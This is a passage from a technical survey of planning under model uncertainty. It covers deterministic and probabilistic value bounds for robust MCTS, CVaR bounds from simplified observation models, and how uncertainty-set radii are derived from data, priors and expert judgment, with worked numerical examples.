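The bounds helped in three problems and hurt in Navigate to Goal. Searching with the bounds will eventually find the best action, but it may do worse than an ordinary search when time is short. In Laser Tag, a much larger problem, choosing the final action by its lower bound did not help even with a horizon of 5. The intervals of different actions still overlapped, and when they overlap, the highest lower bound is only weak evidence of which action is best.

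### Adding model error

*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) extends the approach to uncertain transition models, but only for agents that can see the state. The missing probability is then also uncertain, because it differs between the models in the uncertainty set.

For each of these models, the planner keeps the probabilities of the sampled next states, without rescaling, and drops the rest. The resulting incomplete models form the projected uncertainty set. The planner cannot get this set by applying the original distance limit to the sampled states alone. Suppose a good machine stays good with probability 0.90, the limit on the total variation distance is 0.05, and the tree contains only the good next state. The true probability of staying good must then lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Applying the limit to the good state alone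 would allow any probability from 0.80 to 1.00, which includes impossible models. The range is too wide because the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and this calculation omits the matching change in the probability of a fault.

The first theorem bounds the robust value of any fixed policy. Let V_tree(P) be the value inside the tree under model P, and M(P) the expected number of periods outside it. If r_min is at most zero and r_max at least zero, then

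min V_tree(P) + r_min · max M(P) ≤ V_rob ≤ min V_tree(P) + r_max · max M(P)

where each minimum and maximum is over the uncertainty set. The proof is short. In every model, the part of the value that the tree misses lies between r_min · M(P) and r_max · M(P). If two functions never differ by more than a certain amount, their minimums can't either.

The theorem doesn't require a rectangular set, and the policy can come from any source, such as a neural network. But the planner still has to find the minimum of V_tree and the maximum of M. For general non-rectangular sets, this can be as hard as the evaluation problem of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, so the theorem is useful only if the planner can compute both for the partial tree.

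As the tree grows, M can only fall, so the allowance for missing outcomes shrinks. When the tree is complete, both bounds equal the robust value.

For rectangular sets, the planner can work backwards through the tree. At each step, it groups all the unsampled next states into one extra outcome. To compute the lower bound, it assigns this outcome a reward of r_min in every remaining period, and for the upper bound it uses r_max instead. The planner then finds the worst distribution over the sampled states and the extra outcome. For total variation sets, it can do this with the sorting procedure described earlier, which has to sort only the sampled states, however many others exist.

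Massas and Indelman total the tree value and the allowance for missing outcomes separately, which can give a slightly wider interval than this calculation. Nature can also choose different probabilities when the agent reaches the same state by different paths. As with the coin flips, this can make the robust value lower than for a single fixed model.

### A two-step example

Suppose the operator can see whether the machine is good or faulty but cannot repair it. The horizon is again three periods, with two transitions, and the failure probability is between 0.05 and 0.15. As before, running a good machine earns 1, running a faulty one earns −4 and stopping earns 0. The operator must decide whether to run the machine now.

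Before any simulation, running now is worth between −7 and 3, because it earns 1 immediately and between −8 and 2 over the two later periods. Stopping now is worth between −8 and 2. The planner searches the action with the higher upper bound, which is running.

In the first simulation, the machine stays good twice. With two periods left, a good machine has a lower bound of

1 + 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−4) = 1.25

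because nature chooses the highest failure probability and the planner assumes the worst about the unsampled fault. The upper bound is 2. One step earlier, an unsampled fault could cost 4 in each of the two later periods, so the lower bound for running now is

1 + 0.85 × 1.25 + 0.15 × (−8) = 0.86

In the second simulation, the machine fails at the first transition and the operator stops it. A faulty machine always stays faulty, so this single path is enough to establish that the value after that failure is exactly 0. The lower bound rises to 1 + 0.85 × 1.25 = 2.06, and the upper bound falls to 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.70.

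| Simulations | Run now | Stop now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 to 3 | −8 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.86 to 3 | −8 to 2 |
| 2 | 2.06 to 2.70 | −8 to 2 |

Running now has a robust value of at least 2.06, and stopping now has one of at most 2. After two simulations, the planner has therefore certified that running is better, although it never tried stopping in the first period or sampled a failure at the second transition. The exact robust value of running now is 2.57.

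For the policy of running the machine as long as it is good, the fixed-policy theorem gives a slightly wider interval from the same tree, 2.00 to 2.72. The tree value is lowest when the failure probability is 0.15 at both transitions, but the missing probability is highest when the failure probability is 0.05 at the first and 0.15 at the second. The theorem combines these two extremes, although no single choice of probabilities produces both. The backward calculation uses the same probabilities for the tree value and the missing probability.

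Massas and Indelman's planner, CAR-MCTS, follows the same procedure. It always explores the action with the highest upper bound, draws next states from the reference model, and prunes an action once its interval lies entirely below another's. If it cannot certify an action before its budget runs out, it returns the one with the highest robust value in the tree, along with that action's interval.

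### An upper bound on the robust value is not an upper bound on the true value

The interval from 2.06 to 2.70 contains the robust value, which is the value in the worst model. If the machine's real failure probability is 0.05, running it as long as it is good earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 2.85, which is above the interval.

If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the lower end is still a lower bound on the true value. The upper end bounds only the value the operator can guarantee in advance. It is useful for comparing actions, but the policy's true value may exceed it.

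To get a value interval, the planner also needs the optimistic upper bound, which assumes the model in the set most favorable to the policy. In the example, this bound is 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.90, so the policy's true value lies between 2.06 and 2.90 for every failure probability in the set. The search can use the same tree to calculate both bounds.

Certification has a similar limit. A certified action has the highest robust value, but another action may be better if the true model is less harmful than the worst one.

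The bounds also cover only the periods within the planner's horizon. If the task continues, the planner must add the lowest and highest possible rewards after the horizon, as Barenboim and Indelman suggest for discounted problems. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the periods after an 11-step horizon can contribute about 90 out of a maximum of 100. A planner with a good estimate of the long-run value could use tighter limits, but it would have to prove that they hold for every model in the set.

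### Tests on Frozen Lake

Massas and Indelman tested their method on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent sometimes slips and lands on a cell it didn't intend. In their version, a slip can carry it several cells away, so one action may have hundreds of possible outcomes.

The first experiment tested the fixed-policy theorem on an 8 by 8 grid with a horizon of six. Each of its 50 runs used different random samples, expanded one policy's tree step by step, and compared the intervals with the exact robust value from the complete tree. The exact value always stayed inside the interval, which narrowed as the tree grew. The theorem guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly checks the implementation.

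A second test compared four planners on a 16 by 16 grid. The agent's true slip probability was 0.05, but the planners assumed values between 0.01 and 0.6. As the assumed value moved away from the true one, CAR-MCTS kept a higher average return than the others. With a horizon of 11, its return stayed close to the maximum up to an assumed slip probability of 0.5, while an ordinary MCTS planner and an earlier robust planner got much worse.

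At 0.6, CAR-MCTS's performance declined as well. The uncertainty set needed a radius of about 0.54 to include the true model, so nature could redirect more than half of the probability at every step, and the planner became very cautious. The experimenters also set the radius using the true slip probability, which a real planner would not know, so each uncertainty set was certain to contain the true model.

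The third test measured speed. With 80 simulations per decision and a horizon of five, CAR-MCTS took 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision on every grid, from 100 states to about a million. The earlier robust planner took 2.1 milliseconds on the smallest grid and 11.6 seconds on the largest, because each of its updates involves every state. On the largest grid, CAR-MCTS used about 0.2 megabytes of memory and the earlier planner used 152 megabytes.

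This shows that a planner can decide quickly in a huge state space, but not that the resulting interval is narrow. Any state on these grids could follow any other, so 80 simulations could cover only a tiny fraction of the outcomes on the largest grid. Even if the sampled outcomes had a combined reference probability of 0.999, a radius of 0.1 would let nature raise the missing probability from 0.001 to 0.101. Over five periods, nature could keep the agent outside the tree for at least 0.9 periods on average. More simulations hardly reduce this average until the tree contains every possible next state, so the bounds work best when each action has few outcomes.

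In another set of tests, on grids of up to 16 by 16, CAR-MCTS with 100 to 200 simulations often certified the best action in around half of decisions. With 500 to 1,000 simulations, it did so in nearly all decisions over much of the range of slip probabilities. All the tests used versions of Frozen Lake, so it is unclear how often certification would succeed in other problems.

### Probabilistic guarantees

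The earlier robust planner is Robust-Power-UCT, which *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first MCTS method for robust planning. It replaces the average over next states with a worst case over an uncertainty set around the observed frequencies. Dam and colleagues prove that the average error of its root value estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n after n simulations, so quadrupling the number of simulations halves the error bound.

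This rate is as good as that of ordinary MCTS, but it doesn't give the planner an interval. The error bound contains an unknown constant that depends on the numbers of states and actions and on the depth of the tree. Dam and colleagues say their analysis cannot determine this dependence. A planner that has run 1,000 simulations therefore can't use the bound to calculate its current error, even though the rate describes how that error will tend to shrink.

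The results also depended strongly on the distance measure. In a Frozen Lake test, the planners assumed a slip probability of 0.3, but the real one was 0.1. An ordinary planner reached the goal in 15 percent of runs, the robust planner with total variation distance in 18 percent, and the robust planner with Wasserstein distance in 58 percent. The Wasserstein version also did better when the assumed slip probability was correct, with 32 percent against 10, so part of its advantage may come from more careful behaviour in general rather than protection against model error.

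Robust Sparse Sampling, the method of Shazman and colleagues, gives a more explicit guarantee. It builds a tree of depth H by drawing C next states from the reference model for each action in each state. At every node, it estimates the worst-case expected value from the C samples. The estimate can be wrong if the samples are unrepresentative, but a large enough C makes this unlikely. For any chosen ε, the theorem gives values of C and H that bring the resulting policy's robust value within ε of the best.

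These values are far too large to use in practice. Suppose there are four actions, γ is 0.9, ρ is 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a policy can earn at most 10. The theorem requires a depth of 11 and about 65 million samples per action at every node to come within 1 of the best robust value, which gives a tree of roughly 10⁹² nodes. Shazman and colleagues used 50 samples and a depth of 3 in their Frozen Lake experiment. That gives a tree of about 8 million nodes, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover settings this small.

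The exponential growth with depth also limits the method's speed. When Massas and Indelman timed it with only two samples per action, a decision took less than a millisecond at depth 1 and more than 200 milliseconds at depth 5. At depth 6, it reached the 20-second time limit. CAR-MCTS took tens of milliseconds at every depth up to 10, because it runs a fixed number of simulations and a deeper tree only makes each one longer.

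Robust Sparse Sampling assumes a failure state that has zero reward and that the agent can never leave under any model in the set. This simplifies the worst-case calculation, but it also allows nature to send the agent to the failure state with probability ρ at every step, from any state. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, no policy can have a robust value above about 9.2, although the largest possible value in a single model is 100.

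To avoid this excessive caution, the experiments of Shazman and colleagues used worst-case updates only where the reference model could be wrong. On an 8 by 8 Frozen Lake, these were the cells next to holes. The average discounted returns over 1,000 runs, with standard errors of about 0.01, were:

| Model error ρ | Robust Sparse Sampling | Ordinary sparse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
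| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

An ordinary planner with the true model earned 0.249. In a second experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, and the reference model underestimated the random disturbances in a narrow zone of the track. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the real disturbances were small and better when they were large.

Massas and Indelman found less benefit. In their tests at depth 3, Robust Sparse Sampling used between 10 and 73 times as many samples as CAR-MCTS, but reached the goal less often and frequently did no better than an ordinary planner. The model error in these tests affected the whole grid, so the planner could not confine worst-case updates to a few cells. This may explain part of the difference. Indelman co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

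Robust Sparse Sampling needs only random next states and works in continuous spaces, which is an advantage over the deterministic bounds. The cart and pole, for example, have continuous positions and speeds, so any single sampled state typically has a probability of zero. A tree of such states would cover none of the probability, and the deterministic bounds would stay as wide as they were at the start.

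### Hidden states and model error together

Barenboim and Indelman allow hidden states but assume that the model is correct. Massas and Indelman allow model error, but only when the agent sees the state. An agent with noisy sensors and an unreliable model needs bounds that handle both hidden states and model error.

The two approaches can be combined for a fixed policy. As with the product chain, the planner can treat the hidden state and the agent's history as a single larger state. The policy then fixes every action, and the theorem of Massas and Indelman applies. For example, the earlier tree for the machine with the alarm lacks only the missed faults. If the failure probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the lowest tree value is 2.350 and the largest M is 0.083, both at 0.15. The policy's robust value therefore lies between 2.02 and 2.43, and its exact value is 2.114.

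Searching for the best policy is harder. The agent must choose the same action in all hidden states that fit its history, but the probability of each state depends on nature's earlier choices, so the planner cannot compare actions at one node without considering the rest of the tree. The best policy may also need to pick actions at random, as in the signal example in the last section, so ruling out actions one by one may not be enough. The planner also has to decide whether nature can change its choices over time and what nature can observe.

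A planner could compute simple bounds from existing results. The fixed-policy theorem gives a lower bound on the best robust value, because the best policy can guarantee at least as much as any policy the planner evaluates. For an upper bound, the planner could apply Barenboim and Indelman's method to one model from the set, since no policy can guarantee more than the best policy earns in that model. For the machine with a failure probability of 0.15, complete trees would give 2.114 for both bounds. In other problems, a gap could remain even with complete trees, because the best policy for one model may do badly in another.

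No published online planner appears to compute these bounds from a partial search tree. Shazman and colleagues list POMDPs as future work. Bovy and colleagues' method for disagreeing experts may be the closest existing one. It computes upper and lower bounds on the best robust value for a finite list of POMDPs, but it works on the whole problem in advance rather than building a tree from the agent's current situation.

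## How can a cheaper model bound the value, or the tail risk, in a costly one?

Sometimes a planner has an accurate model that is too slow to plan with. For example, a robot may have a large neural network that calculates how likely each camera image is at each position, but a search tree would need thousands of these calculations before every move. The robot can instead plan with a much smaller network, using it as the reference model and the large network in place of the true model. Since the planner has both models, it can in principle compute the discrepancy between them instead of assuming a limit on it.

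### Simplifying the observation model

Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, bound the expected value when the two models differ only in their observation probabilities. Let Δ(s) be the total variation distance between the two observation distributions in state s. A fixed policy's values in the two models then differ by at most

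Σₜ Wₜ · E[Δ(sₜ)]

The sum runs over future periods. Wₜ is the difference between the largest and smallest total reward the agent could earn from period t on, and the expectation is over the states the agent visits in the simplified model. The paper leaves out the factor of ½ in the distance but multiplies by the largest absolute reward instead of the range. If rewards run from −R to R, these two differences cancel.

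This is the simulation lemma with errors weighted by visits. Suppose the simplified alarm model detects a fault with probability 0.8, as before, but the accurate model gives 0.75. The models agree when the machine is good. With p = 0.10, the machine is faulty with probability 0.10 at the first alarm reading and 0.19 at the second. The first reading can affect two periods and the second only one, so the bound is

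0.10 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.19 × 0.05 × 5 ≈ 0.10

The policy of stopping for good at the first alarm is worth 2.305 in the simplified model, so its value in the accurate model lies between 2.21 and 2.40. Its exact value in the accurate model is 2.260. If the planner assumed an error of 0.05 in every state, the bound on the difference between the two models' values would be 0.75 instead of 0.10.

The planner still has to find Δ without running the accurate model during planning. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues split the work into two stages:

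1. Before the robot starts, a program samples states from the whole state space and uses both observation models to estimate Δ at each one.
2. During planning, the program looks up these stored values. For each simulated state and action, it averages them, giving more weight to the states that the action is likely to lead to.

The planner multiplies each average by Wₜ and adds up the results along its simulated runs, as if they were a second kind of reward. An existing planner therefore needs only a small change to compute the bound.

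### The probabilistic guarantee

A planner of this kind estimates both the value and the bound from samples, and represents each belief by a finite set of weighted sample states, called particles. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's value in the accurate model differs from the planner's estimate by at most the estimated bound plus a margin for the error from both uses of sampling. This margin can be made arbitrarily small by using enough samples.

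However, the theorem requires more than a billion particles per belief to keep the particle error in the value below 10 percent of the largest possible value with 95 percent confidence. That figure is for a horizon of 15 without discounting, as in the paper's experiment, and under the most favourable assumptions. In practice, the guarantee shows that the method converges but doesn't supply an interval for a real planning session. It is still useful for comparing actions, because the allowance is the same for all of them and so doesn't change which one has the highest lower bound.

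In the experiment, an agent had to leave a walled arena through a gate without touching the walls. Near six beacons, its position sensor's readings followed a mixture of 1,126 Gaussian distributions, which the simplified model replaced with a single Gaussian. Elsewhere the two models were identical. Over 100 runs with each model, the planner was much faster with the simplified one, even though it also had to compute the bound.

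The bound also affected which actions looked best. An agent that maximised the lower bound tended to avoid the beacons, because the two models differed only there. But the sensor was also most accurate there, so avoiding model error meant giving up information. The experiment counted how often the choices differed, which doesn't show whether following the lower bound would have earned more reward.

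Kong and Indelman (2024), in *Simplified POMDP Planning with an Alternative Observation Space and Formal Performance Guarantees*, replace the observations with simpler ones, such as lower-resolution images. Their planner can use the original observations in some parts of the search tree and the simpler ones in the rest. It adjusts this split until one action's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. In the case they study most closely, the simpler observation reveals the state, which makes planning easier but overestimates the value. With p = 0.10, an operator who could see the machine's state would earn 2.71, while the best policy that relies on the alarm earns 2.307. The planner's bounds apply to the best policy rather than to a given one.

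### Conditional value at risk

An average can hide rare disasters. When the machine policy is worth 2.305 on average, its total reward in a single run has this distribution:

| Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.170 |
| −2 | 0.016 |
| −3 | 0.016 |
| −7 | 0.004 |

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of such a distribution at level α is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Here the worst 5 percent includes all the runs with a negative total and some with a total of 1. The average reward in this group is −1.89, so the CVaR at level 0.05 is a cost of 1.89. At level 1, CVaR is the expected cost.

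For a random cost C, the general definition is

CVaR_α(C) = min over w of { w + E[max(C − w, 0)] / α }

The best w is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. The formula also works when many outcomes have exactly the threshold cost and only some belong to the worst fraction.

The tail can be much more sensitive to model error than the average. If p is 0.15 instead of 0.10, the policy's value falls by 0.19, but the average reward in the worst 5 percent falls by 1.19, from −1.89 to −3.08.

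### Bounding CVaR with the simplified model

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, bound the CVaR of a policy's total cost in two steps. They first add up the expected discrepancies between the two models at each step, again averaging over the beliefs the agent reaches in the simplified model. The cumulative distributions of total cost under the two models differ by at most this sum, e, at any threshold. As in the simulation lemma, this holds because the two copies of the process have the same total cost unless they separate.

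The second step turns e into bounds on CVaR. Let C(α) be the CVaR in the accurate model, Ĉ(α) the CVaR in the simplified one, and c_max the highest total cost possible in either. If e is below α and α + e is at most 1, then

C(α) ≤ (e/α) · c_max + (1 − e/α) · Ĉ(α − e)

C(α) ≥ (1 + e/α) · Ĉ(α + e) − (e/α) · Ĉ(e)

For example, let α = 0.2, e = 0.05 and c_max = 100. Suppose the simplified model's CVaR is 52 at level 0.05, 40 at level 0.15 and 34 at level 0.25. The bounds are

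- upper: 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55
- lower: 1.25 × 34 − 0.25 × 52 = 29.5

An error of 0.05 means that up to 5 percent of the probability can move between outcomes. In the worst case, it moves from the lowest-cost outcomes to a cost of 100. The worst 20 percent then consists of this 5 percent and the simplified model's worst 15 percent, with an average cost of 55. In the best case, the worst 5 percent moves to the lowest-cost outcome. The new worst 20 percent is then what remains of the simplified model's worst 25 percent, with an average cost of 29.5. This is the sorting procedure for total variation sets, applied to total costs instead of next states. These averages are the tightest possible bounds if the planner knows only e, the range of costs and the simplified model's distribution.

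The upper bound becomes trivial once e reaches α. With e = 0.2, the entire worst 20 percent of outcomes could have a cost of 100, so the upper bound is 100 whatever the simplified model predicts. A planner who cares about the worst 1 percent therefore needs e to be well below 0.01. Over 50 steps, the average discrepancy per step would have to be well below 0.0002. The total doesn't always grow in proportion to the horizon, though, because steps on which the two models agree add nothing.

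Pariente and Indelman omit the factor of ½ from their distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The probabilities of any single event differ by at most half this distance, so the bounds still hold if a planner halves the paper's e.

A single number e also weights errors equally across the distribution. The earlier paper *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2024) gives a lower bound that can be tighter. For each cost threshold, it counts a discrepancy between the models only if the run could still finish below that threshold. Once the run's cost is too high for that, later discrepancies no longer affect that part of the distribution.

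### Sampling error

The planner usually estimates Ĉ from simulated runs. With N independent runs, a standard inequality limits the gap between the sampled and the actual cumulative distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in the direction that matters for one of the bounds is at most

η = √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

The planner replaces e with e + η in the formulas. For N = 600 and δ = 0.05, η is about 0.05. In the example above, this doubles the effective error to 0.10 and raises the upper bound from 55 to more than 71. Reducing η to 0.01 takes about 15,000 runs. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so the planner can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold.

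The guarantee requires a known maximum cost. The planner can multiply the largest possible cost per step by the number of steps, but the result may be far higher than any realistic total. Pariente and Indelman therefore also propose using the highest cost in the simulated runs instead, for which their theorem gives a lower confidence level, (1 − δ)(N/(N + 1) − e).

This second guarantee fails for rare disasters. Suppose a run costs 10,000 with probability 0.0001 and nothing otherwise, and the two models are identical. The CVaR at level 0.2 is 5. But 600 simulated runs contain no disaster about 94 percent of the time, and the upper bound is then 0. According to the theorem, the bound should hold about 95 percent of the time, but it holds only about 6 percent of the time. The proof covers only runs that cost no more than the sampled maximum, whereas CVaR also depends on runs that cost more.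 A planner who needs a guarantee should use a known maximum cost instead of the sampled one.

### Separating safe from dangerous plans

Pariente and Indelman tested the bounds on three problems. In Light-Dark, an agent crosses a plane to a goal and can locate itself more accurately near beacons. In Laser Tag, it has to find and tag an opponent using eight noisy distance measurements. In Push, it moves an object to a target. Each problem contains areas with high penalties. The accurate observation models were mixtures of hundreds or thousands of Gaussians, and the simplified models used a single Gaussian.

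For each problem, they chose one safe and one dangerous sequence of actions and computed bounds on the CVaR at level 0.5 from 600 simulated runs. The table gives e as they define it, without the factor of ½:

| | e, safe path | e, dangerous path | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Dark | 0.36 | 0.38 | 20.9 times |
| Laser Tag | 0.53 | 0.52 | 8.9 times |
| Push | 0.20 | 0.24 | 7.6 times |

The intervals for the safe and dangerous paths did not overlap in any of the three problems. In Laser Tag and Push, they were similar over short horizons and separated only when the dangerous path approached a penalty area, so the separation came from a real difference in risk. The speed-up is relative to computing ordinary confidence bounds with the accurate model.

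They also evaluated a neural network policy that reacts to its beliefs, trained with BetaZero. In Light-Dark, at level 0.1, the bounds correctly showed that this policy was less risky than the dangerous path. The simplified model made this evaluation about five times faster for horizons of 4 to 12 steps and 100 to 1,000 simulated runs.

The Laser Tag result is weaker evidence than it looks. Because e is above 0.5, the upper bound is the highest cost in the 600 simulated runs, and the paper's theorem gives it only about 45 percent confidence. Halving e and adding the sampling error brings the total down to about 0.31, which makes the formula informative again. But a guaranteed maximum cost would have to allow for a penalty of 300 at each of eight steps, which would push the safe path's upper bound above 1,000. The experiments show that the bounds can rank plans with very different risks, but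 they don't show that the intervals are reliable enough to certify a policy.

The speed-ups also depend on how slow the accurate observation model is. The method still samples from the transition model, so it saves time only if the transition model is faster than the accurate observation model. For a robot with a simple sensor and a slow physics simulator, the method could increase planning time.

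### Beliefs and hidden costs

In theory, the CVaR bounds also cover simplified transition models, because they compare the probabilities of moving from one belief to the next. But Pariente and Indelman say that there is not yet a tractable way to estimate the discrepancy between two belief-transition models. To find the probability of a single next belief, the planner would have to consider every hidden state and observation that could produce it. The practical method therefore simplifies only the observation model, where the planner can compare the original and simplified observation distributions state by state.

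The agent must update its beliefs by the same rule in both models, as in the simulation lemma. In the experiments, it always used the simplified model for these updates.

The costs in these bounds are also averages over the agent's belief. Suppose the agent believes that an action has a 5 percent chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, and no observation will reveal the outcome. The calculation records a cost of 5 with certainty, so the CVaR at level 0.05 is 5, while the CVaR of the actual cost is 100. This averaging doesn't change expected values, but it can hide the unlikely, high costs that determine tail risk. A planner can avoid the problem by adding up the costs of the simulated hidden states instead. The bounds still apply, because the two copies have the same total cost whenever they go through the same states, observations and actions.

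### Using the bounds when the true model is unknown

The CVaR formulas require only the maximum cost, the reference model's distribution of total costs, and e. Without an accurate model to compare with, the planner needs a discrepancy bound for each state and action from another source. It can average these bounds over the states that the policy visits in the reference model and add them up to get e. It also needs a maximum cost that holds in every model in the uncertainty set.

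The planner can compare hidden states and histories instead of belief transitions, so the bounds also work for errors in the transition model, provided the policy is fixed.

For the machine with a failure probability between 0.05 and 0.15, the visit-weighted errors at the two transitions are 0.05 and 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405, so e is 0.0905. This exceeds α = 0.05, so the planner learns only that the average reward in the worst 5 percent of outcomes is at least −7.

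At level 0.2, the average reward in the worst 20 percent of runs is 0.28 in the reference model. The formulas bound the true value between −3.34 and 1.42. Calculating it directly for every p in the set gives a narrower interval, from −0.06 to 0.86. The lower bound is loose because it covers the case where the whole error of 0.0905 falls on runs with a total reward of −7. Such a run requires an early fault and two missed alarms, and its probability rises only from 0.004 to 0.006 when p increases from 0.10 to 0.15.

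## Where does the discrepancy bound come from?

The guarantees for all the value intervals so far hold only if the given error limit is correct. Planners get their limits from recorded transitions, Bayesian statistics, expert judgment and engineering tolerances, and none of these protects against every kind of error.

### Counting transitions

Suppose the agent sees the state, and a log contains n independent transitions from one state under one action. The planner can use the observed frequencies P̂ as the reference distribution. If there are k possible next states, then for any ρ

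Pr[ TV(P̂, P) ≥ ρ ] ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) e^(−2nρ²)

Tsachy Weissman and co-authors published this inequality in 2003. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates it for the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance.

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) uses this kind of inequality to build uncertainty sets. The proof uses the fact that the total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any event. With k next states there are 2ᵏ events, but the impossible event and the certain event have no error, which leaves 2ᵏ − 2. For each of these, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most e^(−2nρ²) that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by ρ or more. Adding up these chances gives the bound.

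Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted failure probability δ gives the radius:

ρ = √( ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) / 2n )

A value interval needs the limits for all states and actions to hold at once. The planner can ensure this by dividing δ by the number of state-action pairs. With 3 states and 2 actions there are six pairs, so each gets a failure probability of 0.05/6. The radii for 95 percent confidence are:

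| | 100 transitions per pair | 10,000 transitions per pair |
|---|---|---|
| One state and action | 0.155 | 0.0155 |
| All six pairs at once | 0.181 | 0.0181 |

A hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller. Correcting for six state-action pairs increases the radius by only 17 percent, because the number of pairs enters through a logarithm. The number of possible next states matters much more. In a model with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a radius of 0.05 requires about 2,800 transitions per pair if each action has three known possible outcomes, and about 141,000 if any state can follow any other.

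A transition missing from the log may still be possible. After 100 transitions without a fire, the probability of fire could still be as high as about 0.03 at 95 percent confidence. Russel and Petrik nevertheless treat every missing transition as impossible in their experiments, to keep the sets from becoming too large. Mardia and colleagues tighten the inequality for large numbers of outcomes, but their version is better only with fewer than about 1.25 transitions per possible next state, where the radius is still above 0.5.

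If the number of outcomes has no limit, no formula can give a useful radius before the planner sees the data. In 2020, Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer derived bounds that depend on the observed frequencies instead. These bounds are small when a few outcomes account for most of the data.

If the operator can see the machine's state, a radius of 0.05 requires 738 observed transitions from the good state. A standard confidence interval for a single probability would need only about 140 if a tenth of the transitions were failures. The general inequality requires more because it must hold even in the worst case, and a frequency near 0.5 varies more than one near 0.1.

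All these figures assume that the number of transitions doesn't depend on the results. An operator who keeps collecting data until the estimate looks good can't claim 95 percent confidence. If the log contains no transitions for some state and action, counting can't justify a radius below 1 for that pair.

### Bayesian sets

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible transition models, and updates it with the log to get a posterior. A credible region is a set that contains the true model with a chosen posterior probability. To build one, the planner can draw many models from the posterior and pick the smallest radius around the average that includes that fraction of them. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) extends this method to distances that weight errors at some next states more than others.

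Russel and Petrik show that a 95 percent credible region is larger than necessary for a lower bound that holds with 95 percent probability. A credible region protects the planner whatever the values of the next states are, but the robust Bellman equation uses only one set of values, V_low. The bound is valid if, for every state and the policy's action there,

min Σ P(s′) V_low(s′) ≤ Σ P*(s′) V_low(s′)

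where P ranges over the uncertainty set and P* is the true distribution. Containing the true model guarantees this, but a set can also satisfy it without containing the true model.

In an example on Russel and Petrik's poster, three next states are worth 10, 5 and −1, and the log contains 4, 6 and 1 transitions to them. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of the expected next value is 5.93. An 80 percent credible region around the average model has a total variation radius of about 0.20, and its lowest expected next value is about 3.8. But the expected next value is above 5.1 with 80 percent posterior probability, and a set with a radius of about 0.07 gives this bound. The smaller set's lower bound holds 80 percent of the time, even though the set contains the true distribution only about a fifth of the time. The poster gives 2.1 and 5.8 for the two bounds, but these figures don't fit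 the posterior it describes, and 5.8 is above the true value of 5.3.

In a full MDP, the planner doesn't know V_low in advance, because it depends on the uncertainty set. Russel and Petrik's algorithm therefore starts with a guess of V_low. For each state and action, it builds a small set that gives a valid bound for the guessed values, and then solves the robust MDP. If the sets aren't valid for the resulting values, it builds new sets that are valid for these values and all earlier ones, and repeats. After 100 unsuccessful rounds, it switches to ordinary credible regions.

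Russel and Petrik tested the method at 95 percent confidence. For a single transition to five states with known values, the tailored bounds failed in about 5 percent of simulated datasets, as intended. Bounds from credible regions and from the concentration inequality never failed, so they were more cautious than necessary. In tests on complete MDPs, even the tailored bounds never failed, which suggests they could be tighter.

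A tailored set's guarantee holds only for the values the planner built it for, whereas a credible region's holds for every policy. A planner who also wants the upper end of the value interval therefore needs a second set for V_high. The stated probability also depends on the prior, and the method gives no guarantee for a fixed true model over repeated datasets.

A strong but inaccurate prior can outweigh good data. Suppose the operator's prior for the failure probability is equivalent to 1,000 observations with 5 percent failures, and the log then contains 15 failures in 100 transitions. The 95 percent credible interval is about 0.046 to 0.074, far below the observed rate of 0.15.

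### Expert judgment and engineering tolerances

Experts can often say which transitions are possible. An engineer who knows that a faulty machine never repairs itself can rule out the transition from faulty to working without any data. Ruling out transitions can shrink the uncertainty set a lot, because the radius computed from transition counts depends strongly on the number of possible next states.

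Experts often give probability ranges that are too narrow, so a planner should compare an expert's earlier ranges with what happened. If only 12 of 20 earlier 90 percent ranges contained the right answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident. Without such a record, the planner can still use the range as an assumption, but has no basis for assigning a confidence level to the resulting value interval.

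An engineering tolerance limits a physical quantity, so the planner has to convert it into a limit on transition probabilities. Suppose a robot's speed can be off by 1 percent, which shifts its expected position by 0.01 metres after a one-metre move. If its position also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the total variation distance between the original and shifted position distributions is about 0.08. The conversion assumes that the noise model is right. The tolerance usually applies to new parts under specified conditions, so it doesn't cover worn wheels or a wet floor.

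### When the log doesn't record the state

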